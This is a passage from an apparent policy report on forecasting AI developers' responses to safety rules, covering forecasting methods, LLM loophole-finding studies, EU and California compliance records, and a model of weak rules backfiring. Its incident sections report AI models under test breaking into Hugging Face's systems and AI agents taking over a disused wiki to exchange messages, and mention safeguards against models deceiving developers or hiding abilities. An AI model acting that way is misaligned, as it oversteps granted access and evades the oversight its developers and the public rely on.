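Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. This rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Accuracy ranged from 8% for the telephone takeover to 92% for the Euphrates dispute. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random, and they counted experts who could think of no similar case as using unaided judgement, so some of the improvement over unaided judgement may come from knowing relevant cases rather than from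 the procedure itself.

AI regulators can draw on many past cases, and their forecast depends on which they use. The French firms that stopped growing at 49 employees suggest that a new threshold would mostly hold back smaller developers. Nvidia's redesigned chips suggest that even a leading company would adjust a product to fit a limit. Asking experts to rate how similar each case is to the AI rule at least makes them explain why one fits better.

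### Tournaments and conditional questions

In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the probability of future events, and organizers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. If someone gives an event an 80% chance, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Prediction markets get probabilities from bets. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 30 cents, traders think the event has roughly a 30% chance.

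Forecasting tournaments have shown that some people consistently predict world events better than others. In a tournament that IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, began in 2011, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found that training, teamwork and averaging forecasts improved accuracy. This was encouraging because, according to Green and Armstrong, Tetlock had earlier found that experts did no better than chance at forecasting foreign-policy conflicts.

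A regulator needs answers to conditional questions, such as "if this rule passes, will any developer withdraw a model from the state within a year?" If the rule doesn't pass, nobody can score the forecast. A tournament that asks about 20 draft rules, of which five become law, gets only five results, which makes it hard to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what the rule would cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI accident. Legislators will pass a strict rule with 80% probability if the accident happens and 20% if it doesn't. A developer will delay its next model with 60% probability after an accident and 10% otherwise, whether or not the rule passes. The correct forecasts are then

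P(delay if the rule passes) = (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 42%

P(delay if it fails) = (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 15%

The rule appears to raise the chance of a delay by 27 percentage points, although in this example it has no effect. Prediction markets have the same problem, because traders profit from predicting what will happen, whatever the cause. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking forecasters about a narrower condition, such as the rule passing without a prior accident, but then even fewer questions would produce a result.

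Forecasting questions about strategic choices are also hard to word, because nobody outside the company could determine whether a developer kept a model small "because of the rule". Outsiders could check whether it reported a model trained with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, but a chip shortage might produce the same result.

Forecasts of whether a bill will pass are much easier to score than forecasts of developers' strategic choices, so some evidence on them exists for AI policy. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested language models on 99 AI bills, of which legislatures adopted 38. A simple rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A model given the bill's text scored 0.80, and one also given earlier events scored 0.89. A regulator could use such forecasts to decide which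 bills to prepare for, but they don't cover what developers do after a bill passes.

### Scenarios and tabletop exercises

Scenario planners write several contrasting accounts of the future and ask how a plan would fare in each. In a tabletop exercise, participants play the parties involved while facilitators introduce events and decide the outcome of each move. In Intelligence Rising, for example, players lead governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Its designers present it as a way to explore possible futures, and nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of its results with later events.

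Such a comparison would be hard. An exercise usually produces one long story, part of which depends on the facilitators' own beliefs about AI. If only part of the story comes true, there is no agreed way to score it.

A few anecdotes suggest that exercises can give useful warnings. *Role Playing* (2020) recounts how senior American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing would be better. The president chose limited bombing, which failed.

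Another anecdote is about how companies adjusted to a government decision. In 1999 New Zealand split what remained of its state electricity generator into three companies. A private competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The players behaved so differently from how the executives thought the market should and would work that the company ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

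People remember exercises whose results came true, so these stories can't show how often exercises are right. They suggest that a simulation may be most useful when its result surprises the people who ordered it, but that those people may then dismiss the result. A regulator can make an exercise testable by running it with several separate groups, giving them a fixed list of outcomes and recording the results before the rule applies. The exercise would then closely resemble Green's simulated interaction.

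### Language models as stand-ins for companies

Simulations would be far cheaper if language models could play the companies. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effects on jobs, cites an existing model of New York City with 8.4 million simulated people. Its builders checked the model's overall behaviour against official statistics. But the paper concludes that such simulations are most likely a complement to existing methods, useful for suggesting and testing hypotheses.

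Le and colleagues ran the most relevant test. They took 153 AI policies from a collection of 1,260 and asked models which of 34 kinds of organisation, such as chipmakers and frontier labs, each policy would help or harm. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to identifying winners and losers. When one model considered all the organisations together, it scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than when separate copies each played one organisation. Letting the copies read each other's answers and revise their own made almost no difference. In a smaller test of one of these models on 20 policies, 20 rounds of messages or debate did not improve the scores.

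So the interaction that helped Green's students doesn't seem to help these models, and another experiment by Le and colleagues suggests a reason. It tested whether simulated organisations would act on a partner's proposal. They took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% after a full persuasive pitch, and 40.5% after the action was merely mentioned as an option. A simulated company may adopt a loophole because the prompt mentioned it, even if a real company would find it too expensive.

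Past cases helped the models more than detailed descriptions did, which fits the evidence for structured analogies. Adding 16 earlier policies with known effects improved the scores in eight of nine set-ups. Giving one model fuller profiles of each organisation's activities and interests lowered its score from 0.61 to 0.45, and adding the earlier policies raised it to 0.72.

The scores need some caution because another language model extracted the "right" answers for the 34 kinds of organisation from published expert analyses. A high score therefore means that a model agreed with commentators. Knowing that a policy will hurt frontier labs also falls far short of knowing whether they will comply, restructure or leave.

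Language models differ from people in ways that could bias a forecast of avoidance. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people care less about losses and future rewards than real people do. A simulated developer that undervalues future rewards would give too little weight to next year's growth and so be too willing to stay below a threshold. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a military wargame. The models showed no clear difference from the experts on about half of the possible actions but deviated in consistent ways on the rest. Because this was a game, the comparison doesn't show how well either group would have predicted a real crisis.

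### Language models as loophole finders

Models get better results when they search for gaps in a law, the kind of adversarial review that Yew and colleagues did by hand. Tax law is a natural place to test this because tax avoidance is common and well documented.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests language models on 36 known American tax schemes. When one step was removed from a scheme, the best models filled the gap correctly slightly more than half the time. In another test, two older models received the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and had to produce a complete scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable one in 11 of 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven. One of o1-preview's schemes, which appears to be new, uses a shared investment fund to give one taxpayer most of a loss and other investors most of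 the matching gain.

The models were much worse at recognizing schemes that don't work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed a step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme would certainly fail. The three more advanced models still judged between 12 and 20 of the altered schemes to be legally arguable. A drafter who relied on a model alone would therefore spend a lot of time closing loopholes that don't exist.

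Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model could find loopholes that governments later closed. They took 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a model to get the best result it could under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found a loophole, they banned that loophole and continued. The model's strategies matched 61% of the removed amendments, and 91% of the strategies matched at least one amendment.

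The result is impressive, but the loopholes were already public, so the model may have read about them in its original training data. The same model without the extra training recovered 54% of the amendments when asked repeatedly. Another language model judged the matches, though it agreed with human reviewers in 93 of the 100 cases they checked. Liu and colleagues treat the output as hypotheses for experts to verify. A test on a new law, before anyone has written about its weaknesses, would be more convincing.

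Other researchers translate laws into formal rules that a computer can search systematically. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) exposed a loophole this way but found that language models weren't good enough at the translation. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the American tax code for only one of the three kinds of prompt it was given.

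Most of the models in these studies are well behind the best ones of December 2026, so current models would probably find more loopholes. Developers can use them too, so a regulator that searches a draft for loopholes before publishing it may only keep up with the companies' lawyers, but without the search it would fall behind them.

### A procedure for regulators

The tests support different methods for different parts of the problem, and a regulator could combine them. For example, a state might want to require a yearly audit of every developer with revenue above a threshold.

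1. **List the possible responses.** Ask several language models to find ways around the draft, and have lawyers discard those that wouldn't work. Add responses other than avoidance, such as leaving the state, merging or lobbying. Close any loophole that honest companies don't need.
2. **Reduce the list to a few outcomes for each major developer.** Include "no change" and "something else", since the right answer may not be on the list.
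3. **Collect past cases.** Ask at least five experts for similar rules in other industries, and have them rate the similarity before they see anyone's forecast. Prefer experts who have worked on the cases they name.
4. **Estimate the incentive.** For decisions a company makes alone, compare the cost of the audit with the profit it would give up by staying below the threshold. None of the methods above gives the size of a response, so use a wide range of costs.
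5. **Simulate the bargaining.** If the outcome depends on negotiation, have about ten separate groups play the developer, the agency and any other important party. Green estimated that ten simulations cost as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, most of it spent writing the description.
6. **Record the forecasts.** Before the rule passes, write down a probability for each outcome, the date by which it should happen and the evidence that would settle it. Do the same for the case where the rule fails.

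Nobody has tested the whole procedure on a safety rule. If the past cases, the incentives and the simulations point to different outcomes, the regulator should treat the developers' response as unknown and prefer a rule that would work under any of those outcomes.

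## What AI developers have done under safety rules so far

While AI safety rules were still drafts, politicians, companies and researchers predicted how developers would respond to them. Few gave a probability or a deadline, so their predictions are harder to score than tournament forecasts. But by December 2026, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for 16 months and California's SB 53 for 11, long enough to compare some of the predictions with what developers did.

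### Threats to leave Europe

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He objected that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk systems. Two days later, he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

OpenAI stayed in the EU after Altman's 2023 threat to leave. In *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, it commits to complying, and in 2026 it reported incidents to the European Commission. But the final Act put general-purpose models in a separate chapter, with lighter duties than high-risk systems have. OpenAI's decision to stay therefore doesn't show that Altman was bluffing, since nobody knows what the company would have done under the draft he criticized. The threat may also have been a bargaining move, in which case the best forecast in 2023 was that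 the two sides would settle.

Several companies did keep AI products out of Europe for a time, but the best-known cases involve other laws:

- **Google** launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. The AI Act had not yet passed.
- **Apple** said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms. They reached European iPhones in April 2025.
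- **Meta** said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. A month earlier, at the Irish privacy regulator's request, it had paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

Meta's case is the most informative, because in the same month it released its text-only Llama 3.1 models in Europe. The largest of them took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU compute threshold. The multimodal models that followed in September, under a licence that excluded Europeans, had at most 90 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest text-only model. Privacy law explains this pattern better than the compute threshold does. If the threshold had been Meta's main worry, it would have held back the large model and released the small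 ones.

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and launched it in July 2026, according to DW. In June, President Trump had ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems.

No leading developer is known to have left the EU because of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. This fits developers' incentives, since they could avoid the duties only by giving up one of their largest markets.

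### The predicted exodus from California

Opponents of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, said it would drive the industry away. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Eight of California's members of Congress also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

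The veto means that nobody can check these forecasts against what happened. The nearest substitute is SB 53, a lighter law. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* suggested that companies might leave California if they found its requirements too burdensome. OpenAI's warning about the new bill was narrower. Its August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked the state not to push small developers out with a liability regime, and to exempt them from duties that large companies could bear more easily. The final law's revenue threshold partly met this request.

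OpenAI was still based in San Francisco in July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and there is no known exodus of frontier developers from California. Moving would have gained them little, because SB 53 defines frontier developers regardless of where their offices are.

Companies can leave a state for reasons unrelated to AI rules, so a simple count of departures can mislead. In July 2024, Elon Musk announced that X and SpaceX would move their headquarters from California to Texas, and blamed a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. The next month, he publicly supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

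### Who signed the European code

Developers can stay in a market without complying with every rule in it. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance with the AI Act, and companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

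Dataconomy reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the code and that Meta publicly refused. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Signing the European code could also have spared OpenAI a second set of duties in California. In his letter, Lehane pointed out that OpenAI had been the first American AI company to announce that it would sign, and asked California to treat developers that had signed the code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, as complying with the state's rules.

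The Commission's guidelines had warned companies that those outside the code might receive more requests for information. The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the questions about safety. The Commission wanted to know:

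- how developers protect their models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission didn't send these questions to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. According to the Commission, its AI Office calls such technical talks "a first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after it gained its powers. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta got more questions because it refused to sign.

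The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, after they had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or ignored informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers gave only cursory summaries, or none. Failing to provide a required summary is evasion rather than avoidance. The Commission can fine companies that keep ignoring its requests.

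Companies seem to resist the copyright and transparency rules more than the safety rules, and xAI's partial signature fits this pattern. One reason may be that copyright owners could use a summary of training data in court. An official who predicted compliance from the amount of paperwork would probably have expected more resistance to the safety rules, because such a summary takes much less work to write than a safety evaluation. Some of the 30 companies may be small ones with no compliance staff, since there are far fewer than 30 frontier developers.

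### A dispute over OpenAI's own promises

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a dispute about compliance can depend on what a company meant by its own wording. The first such dispute began five weeks after the law took effect. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

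OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. For such models, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop them from deceiving their developer or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for autonomy, so it had relied on substitute measures and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group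 Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it remained unclear who was right. OpenAI had adopted that version of its framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it is unlikely to have written the passage vaguely to escape the law. But the ambiguity became useful to OpenAI once the law applied. OpenAI explained its reading in a safety report published with the model, rather than amending the framework beforehand and justifying the change, as SB 53 allows.

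Some evidence suggests that developers are also promising less. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Their legal departments may have wanted fewer binding promises, or the companies may have feared falling behind rivals, which would lead them to do the same without any law. Nobody has separated the two causes.

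### The Hugging Face incident and California's reporting rule

In July 2026, OpenAI models gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). None of the incidents triggered SB 53's reporting rule, and the public learned of them because the companies chose to disclose them.

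SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms. Mayer Brown (2025) sets out the definition. Three of the forms require actual harm:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.

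California Assembly staff wrote in their analysis of the bill that a catastrophic risk means a risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face incident caused no reported injuries and no reported damage on that scale.

The fourth form requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, and KQED reports that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is debatable, because the test measured skill at hacking rather than willingness to deceive OpenAI. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the incident would have had to materially increase catastrophic risk, and according to Pho, the state concluded that it didn't meet the law's threshold.

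Researchers had warned about internal deployment in general. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites several warnings from earlier that year, including one by Stix and colleagues and one by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. A main concern was that AI systems might help build their successors inside a company, where outsiders couldn't follow what was happening. None of these warnings included a forecast that a model under test would break into another company's systems in the summer of 2026.

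California's legislators had heard the general warning. They required developers to summarize the risks from internal use and to say in any critical incident report whether the incident involved such use. They foresaw where an incident might happen, but their rules didn't cover this one because they tied most of the reporting duty to deaths, injuries and very large losses, which left out serious incidents that cause none of these.

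The gap did not arise because OpenAI moved its testing in-house to escape SB 53. Developers have long used models internally before releasing them. According to Pistillo, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in March 2023, well before any of these laws existed. If the rules were pushing developers towards internal deployment, one sign would be a growing delay between a model's first internal use and its release. Companies don't routinely publish the date of first internal use, so regulators would have to ask for it.

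Silence from other developers is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had disclosed no such incidents when KQED reported on the matter in July. They may not have had any, or they may have had no duty to disclose them.

### Whether EU law covers unreleased models

European law covered at least part of the incident. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and to report serious incidents. It is less clear whether the law covered the internal research model, which had the largest role. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk begin when a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI never released the research model.

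Pistillo, who works at the safety lab Apollo Research, had gone through the arguments seven months before the incident. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It also applies to companies in the EU that use AI systems, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output used there. A developer whose European staff work with an unreleased system could fall under any of these clauses. A developer whose staff use it only in San Francisco has a better case that none of them apply.

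Two exemptions weigh against applying the Act to internal deployment. One is for scientific research, and the other is for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo reconciles these provisions by dividing a model's life into stages. In Pistillo's reading, the Act doesn't cover testing before internal deployment, but it applies once the company starts using the model internally, unless the model's only purpose is scientific research.

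On that reading, a research model still under evaluation would probably be exempt, but the testing exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how the exemption applied when a model left a contained test and affected real systems, and that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed updating.

OpenAI still notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. The code of practice may help explain why. Its duties on serious incidents apply across a model's whole life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and it sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. By signing the code, OpenAI had accepted clearer duties for unreleased models than the Act contains. Meta didn't sign, so if it had a similar incident, the Commission would have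 to rely more on the disputed text of the law.

OpenAI later filed another report, about AI agents that had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. Outside researchers had found the activity, and The Next Web notes that a system that relies on companies to be the first to notice incidents works badly when they aren't. It also isn't clear which deadline applied, because nobody had shown any measurable harm.

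### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to SB 53. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect the models better throughout development.

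One explanation is that OpenAI had learned from its own incident. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had also paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that had accepted that expense and delay might well think others should take the same precautions.

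The request also served OpenAI's interests, because it could reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer and might hold back competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that large companies could absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than their rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit.

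How well the second explanation works depends on whom the new duties would cover. If they applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53's heavier duties do, they would spare startups and affect rivals such as Google and Meta, which can easily pay. OpenAI would still benefit, though. Suppose the safeguards cost each developer $200 million, and OpenAI has already decided to pay. Without a law, it is $200 million worse off than a rival that does nothing. A law would remove that disadvantage by making the rival pay too, and OpenAI's own costs wouldn't change. A company in that position would support the amendment whether it cared only about safety or only about profit.

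The details of the request give a little more evidence about motive. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face incident but seems to leave out the German wiki incident, in which nobody had reported any theft of information. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, two weeks after making its request, and its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web. They may therefore have known about it when they proposed the definition, but that wouldn't show that they chose the wording to exclude it.

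The request was also part of a wider change of strategy. In 2025, OpenAI supported a national approach that would limit state laws, and its president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed such laws. A year later, OpenAI was helping to write some state laws. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's tense negotiations over a law to protect young people who use chatbots. Anthropic negotiated its way out of that law's scope by pointing out that it doesn't allow users under 18. Legislators adjusted the scope to fit this existing policy, so Anthropic didn't have to restructure anything. Nair (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed four California bills in September, including one on independent assessments of AI risk.

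In his regulatory dialectic, Kane expected firms to lobby for softer rules. OpenAI did so in 2025, then reversed its position after an incident that neither it nor the state had planned for. A forecast based on its 2025 position would have been wrong within a year.

California couldn't change the rule immediately, even with a leading developer asking for a stronger law. On 4 September, three legislators who had worked on the state laws (Wiener in California, Alex Bores in New York and Daniel Didech in Illinois) asked AI companies to form a voluntary safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). In November, Singer and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to arrange.

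### How many models the thresholds cover

Developers' responses also affect how many models a compute threshold covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a 90% chance that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median forecast of 165.

They began with the total compute that the world would use for AI. One source suggested that it would grow 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the first three times as much weight:

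(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Finally, they split the training compute between large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023 and counted the models above each threshold.

Kumar and Manning started from about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of April 2025. Assuming steady growth, their forecast implies roughly 50 to 80 by December 2026. Bertuzzi's report that tens of models were about to pass the threshold in April 2026 fits this growth, but it isn't a count. The forecast therefore looks plausible, though it can't be scored until the end of 2028.

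The American threshold covers far fewer models. Kumar and Manning counted two above 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025 and expected 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. The explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency* found three models that met both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue test. If the forecast is right, a law that first covered a handful of models will cover dozens within three years of taking effect, even if legislators don't amend it.

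Kumar and Manning didn't try to predict avoidance, but they warned that the rules might make companies less willing to release models above a threshold, which would make their forecast too high. A shortage of larger firms revealed the effect of the Finnish tax, but the forecast range is too wide for a shortfall of models in 2028 to reveal the size of this response. If there would have been 165 models without the rule and it deterred a third of them, the count would be 110, which is still inside the range.

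Other changes could also hide developers' response to the rules. The count includes Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe, which the AI Act wouldn't cover, and leaves out modified versions of existing models, which it might cover. For a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run, Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is much easier for a small agency to plan for.

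### Predictions and outcomes

| Prediction | Who made it | What had happened by December 2026 | Did the rule cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act | Altman, May 2023 | It stayed and signed the code of practice | Untested, because legislators changed the draft |
| Meta would withhold multimodal models from the EU | Meta, July 2024 | It did so that September | Probably privacy law more than the AI Act |
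| SB 1047 would drive people and companies out of California | Kwon and members of Congress, August 2024 | Newsom vetoed the bill | Untested |
| Companies might leave California over SB 53 | Wharton | No exodus known | No effect to explain |
| Internal deployment could escape oversight | Stix and colleagues, Adler and others, 2025 | The Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53's reporting rule | No, internal testing came before the rules |
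| Firms lobby to soften rules | Kane | OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked for a stronger version | The opposition, yes; the reversal followed an incident |
| 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 | Kumar and Manning, April 2025 | Tens of models near or above the threshold | Too early to tell |

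## Side effects to expect from AI safety rules

Many AI products are built by two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it to a particular use, such as summarizing medical records. A safety rule for one company can change how much safety work the other does, so the people writing the rule have to decide whom it covers as well as how strict it is.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) described the relationship between a model maker and an adapter as a game in which each tries to earn as much as possible. They found that a weak safety rule for the adapter alone can make the product less safe than having no rule.

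### How a weak rule can backfire

In the simplest version of the game, safety is a number that starts at 0. The model maker moves first and raises it to b₀, at a cost of c₀b₀². The adapter then raises it to b₁, at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)². Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. Safer products earn more, so revenue is r × b₁, and the model maker gets a share s of it. The profits are

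model maker: s × r × b₁ − c₀b₀²

adapter: (1 − s) × r × b₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

Suppose the companies split revenue evenly, r is 2 and both cost coefficients are 1. Each company then receives b₁ before costs.

Without a rule, an adapter that adds x units of safety gains x in revenue and pays x². Its net gain, x − x², is largest when x is 0.5, so it adds 0.5 whatever the model maker has done. The model maker knows this and faces the same trade-off, so it adds 0.5 too. Final safety is 1, and each company earns 1 in revenue minus 0.5² in costs, or 0.75.

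Now suppose a regulator requires the adapter's finished product to reach 0.95. Safety falls from 1 to 0.95, because the model maker stops contributing. If the model maker adds nothing, the adapter will do all the work itself, since it still earns 0.95 − 0.95² ≈ 0.05, which is better than leaving the market with nothing. The model maker then receives 0.95 at no cost, compared with the 0.75 it earned before. Adding a little safety wouldn't raise its earnings, because any contribution up to 0.45 would only replace work that the adapter has to do anyway.

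A second safety floor, requiring the model maker to reach 0.5, removes that option. The adapter then adds its usual 0.5, safety returns to 1, and each company earns 0.75 again.

With these numbers, a floor that applies only to the adapter lowers safety if it is set anywhere between 0.75 and 1. Below 0.75, the model maker earns more by doing its usual share. Above 1, safety rises, but the model maker contributes only enough to keep the adapter from leaving. A cautious legislature that sets the floor slightly below current practice, expecting it to be harmless, would therefore lower safety.

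Stricter floors on both companies can leave both better off. If the model maker must reach 0.6 and the finished product 1.2, each company adds 0.6 and earns 1.2 − 0.6² = 0.84. The companies couldn't rely on promising each other to do this, because once the model maker had added 0.6, the adapter could raise its earnings to 0.85 by adding only 0.5. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

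In the paper, the companies bargain over the revenue share after the regulator announces the floors, so a heavily burdened adapter could demand more than half. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed share, some weak floor still backfires unless one company takes all the revenue. In their simulations, floors also backfired under several standard models of bargaining. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the model maker keeps more of the revenue.

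No known study has tested this result on real firms. The game also assumes that the adapter can do whatever safety work the model maker skips. That is plausible for a customer-service chatbot that gives rude answers, but much less so for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since an adapter may be unable to find or remove that ability. The result is therefore more relevant to rules about particular uses, such as the EU's duties for high-risk systems, than to rules about catastrophic risk. A regulator could check for the effect by comparing model makers' published test results from year to year and asking adapters whether they have taken over any of the tests.

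### Seven other effects, ranked

The table ranks seven other side effects by how strong the evidence is that safety rules would cause them, not by how likely they are to happen. The campaign for a single federal law, for example, is already under way, but it has several other causes.

| Effect | Evidence | Sign to look for within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More work kept internal | Many duties begin at release, and internal models are already well ahead of public ones | A longer delay between first internal use and release |
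| 2. Second-tier developers staying under size limits | Strong studies of other industries, but no known AI case | Revenue that stalls just below $500 million while use keeps growing |
| 3. Relabelling between provider and deployer | Many precedents, but no documented AI case | Contracts that pass the provider's role to the customer |
| 4. Later European releases | Several delays, mostly because of other laws | Large models that reach Britain before the EU |
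| 5. Concentration | A short-lived effect after the GDPR | Smaller developers that sell out or stop training models |
| 6. Customers moving to open-weight models | Customers are moving, but for price and flexibility | Faster switching soon after a rule takes effect |
| 7. Pressure for a single federal law | A real campaign with several causes | Lobbying reports that name the state safety laws |

### Keeping the best models inside the company

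A developer that doesn't release a model needs no transparency report for it under the three state laws, and may also escape the EU's duties. Before 2008, banks responded to a similar boundary by moving loans into conduits, where capital rules were lighter.

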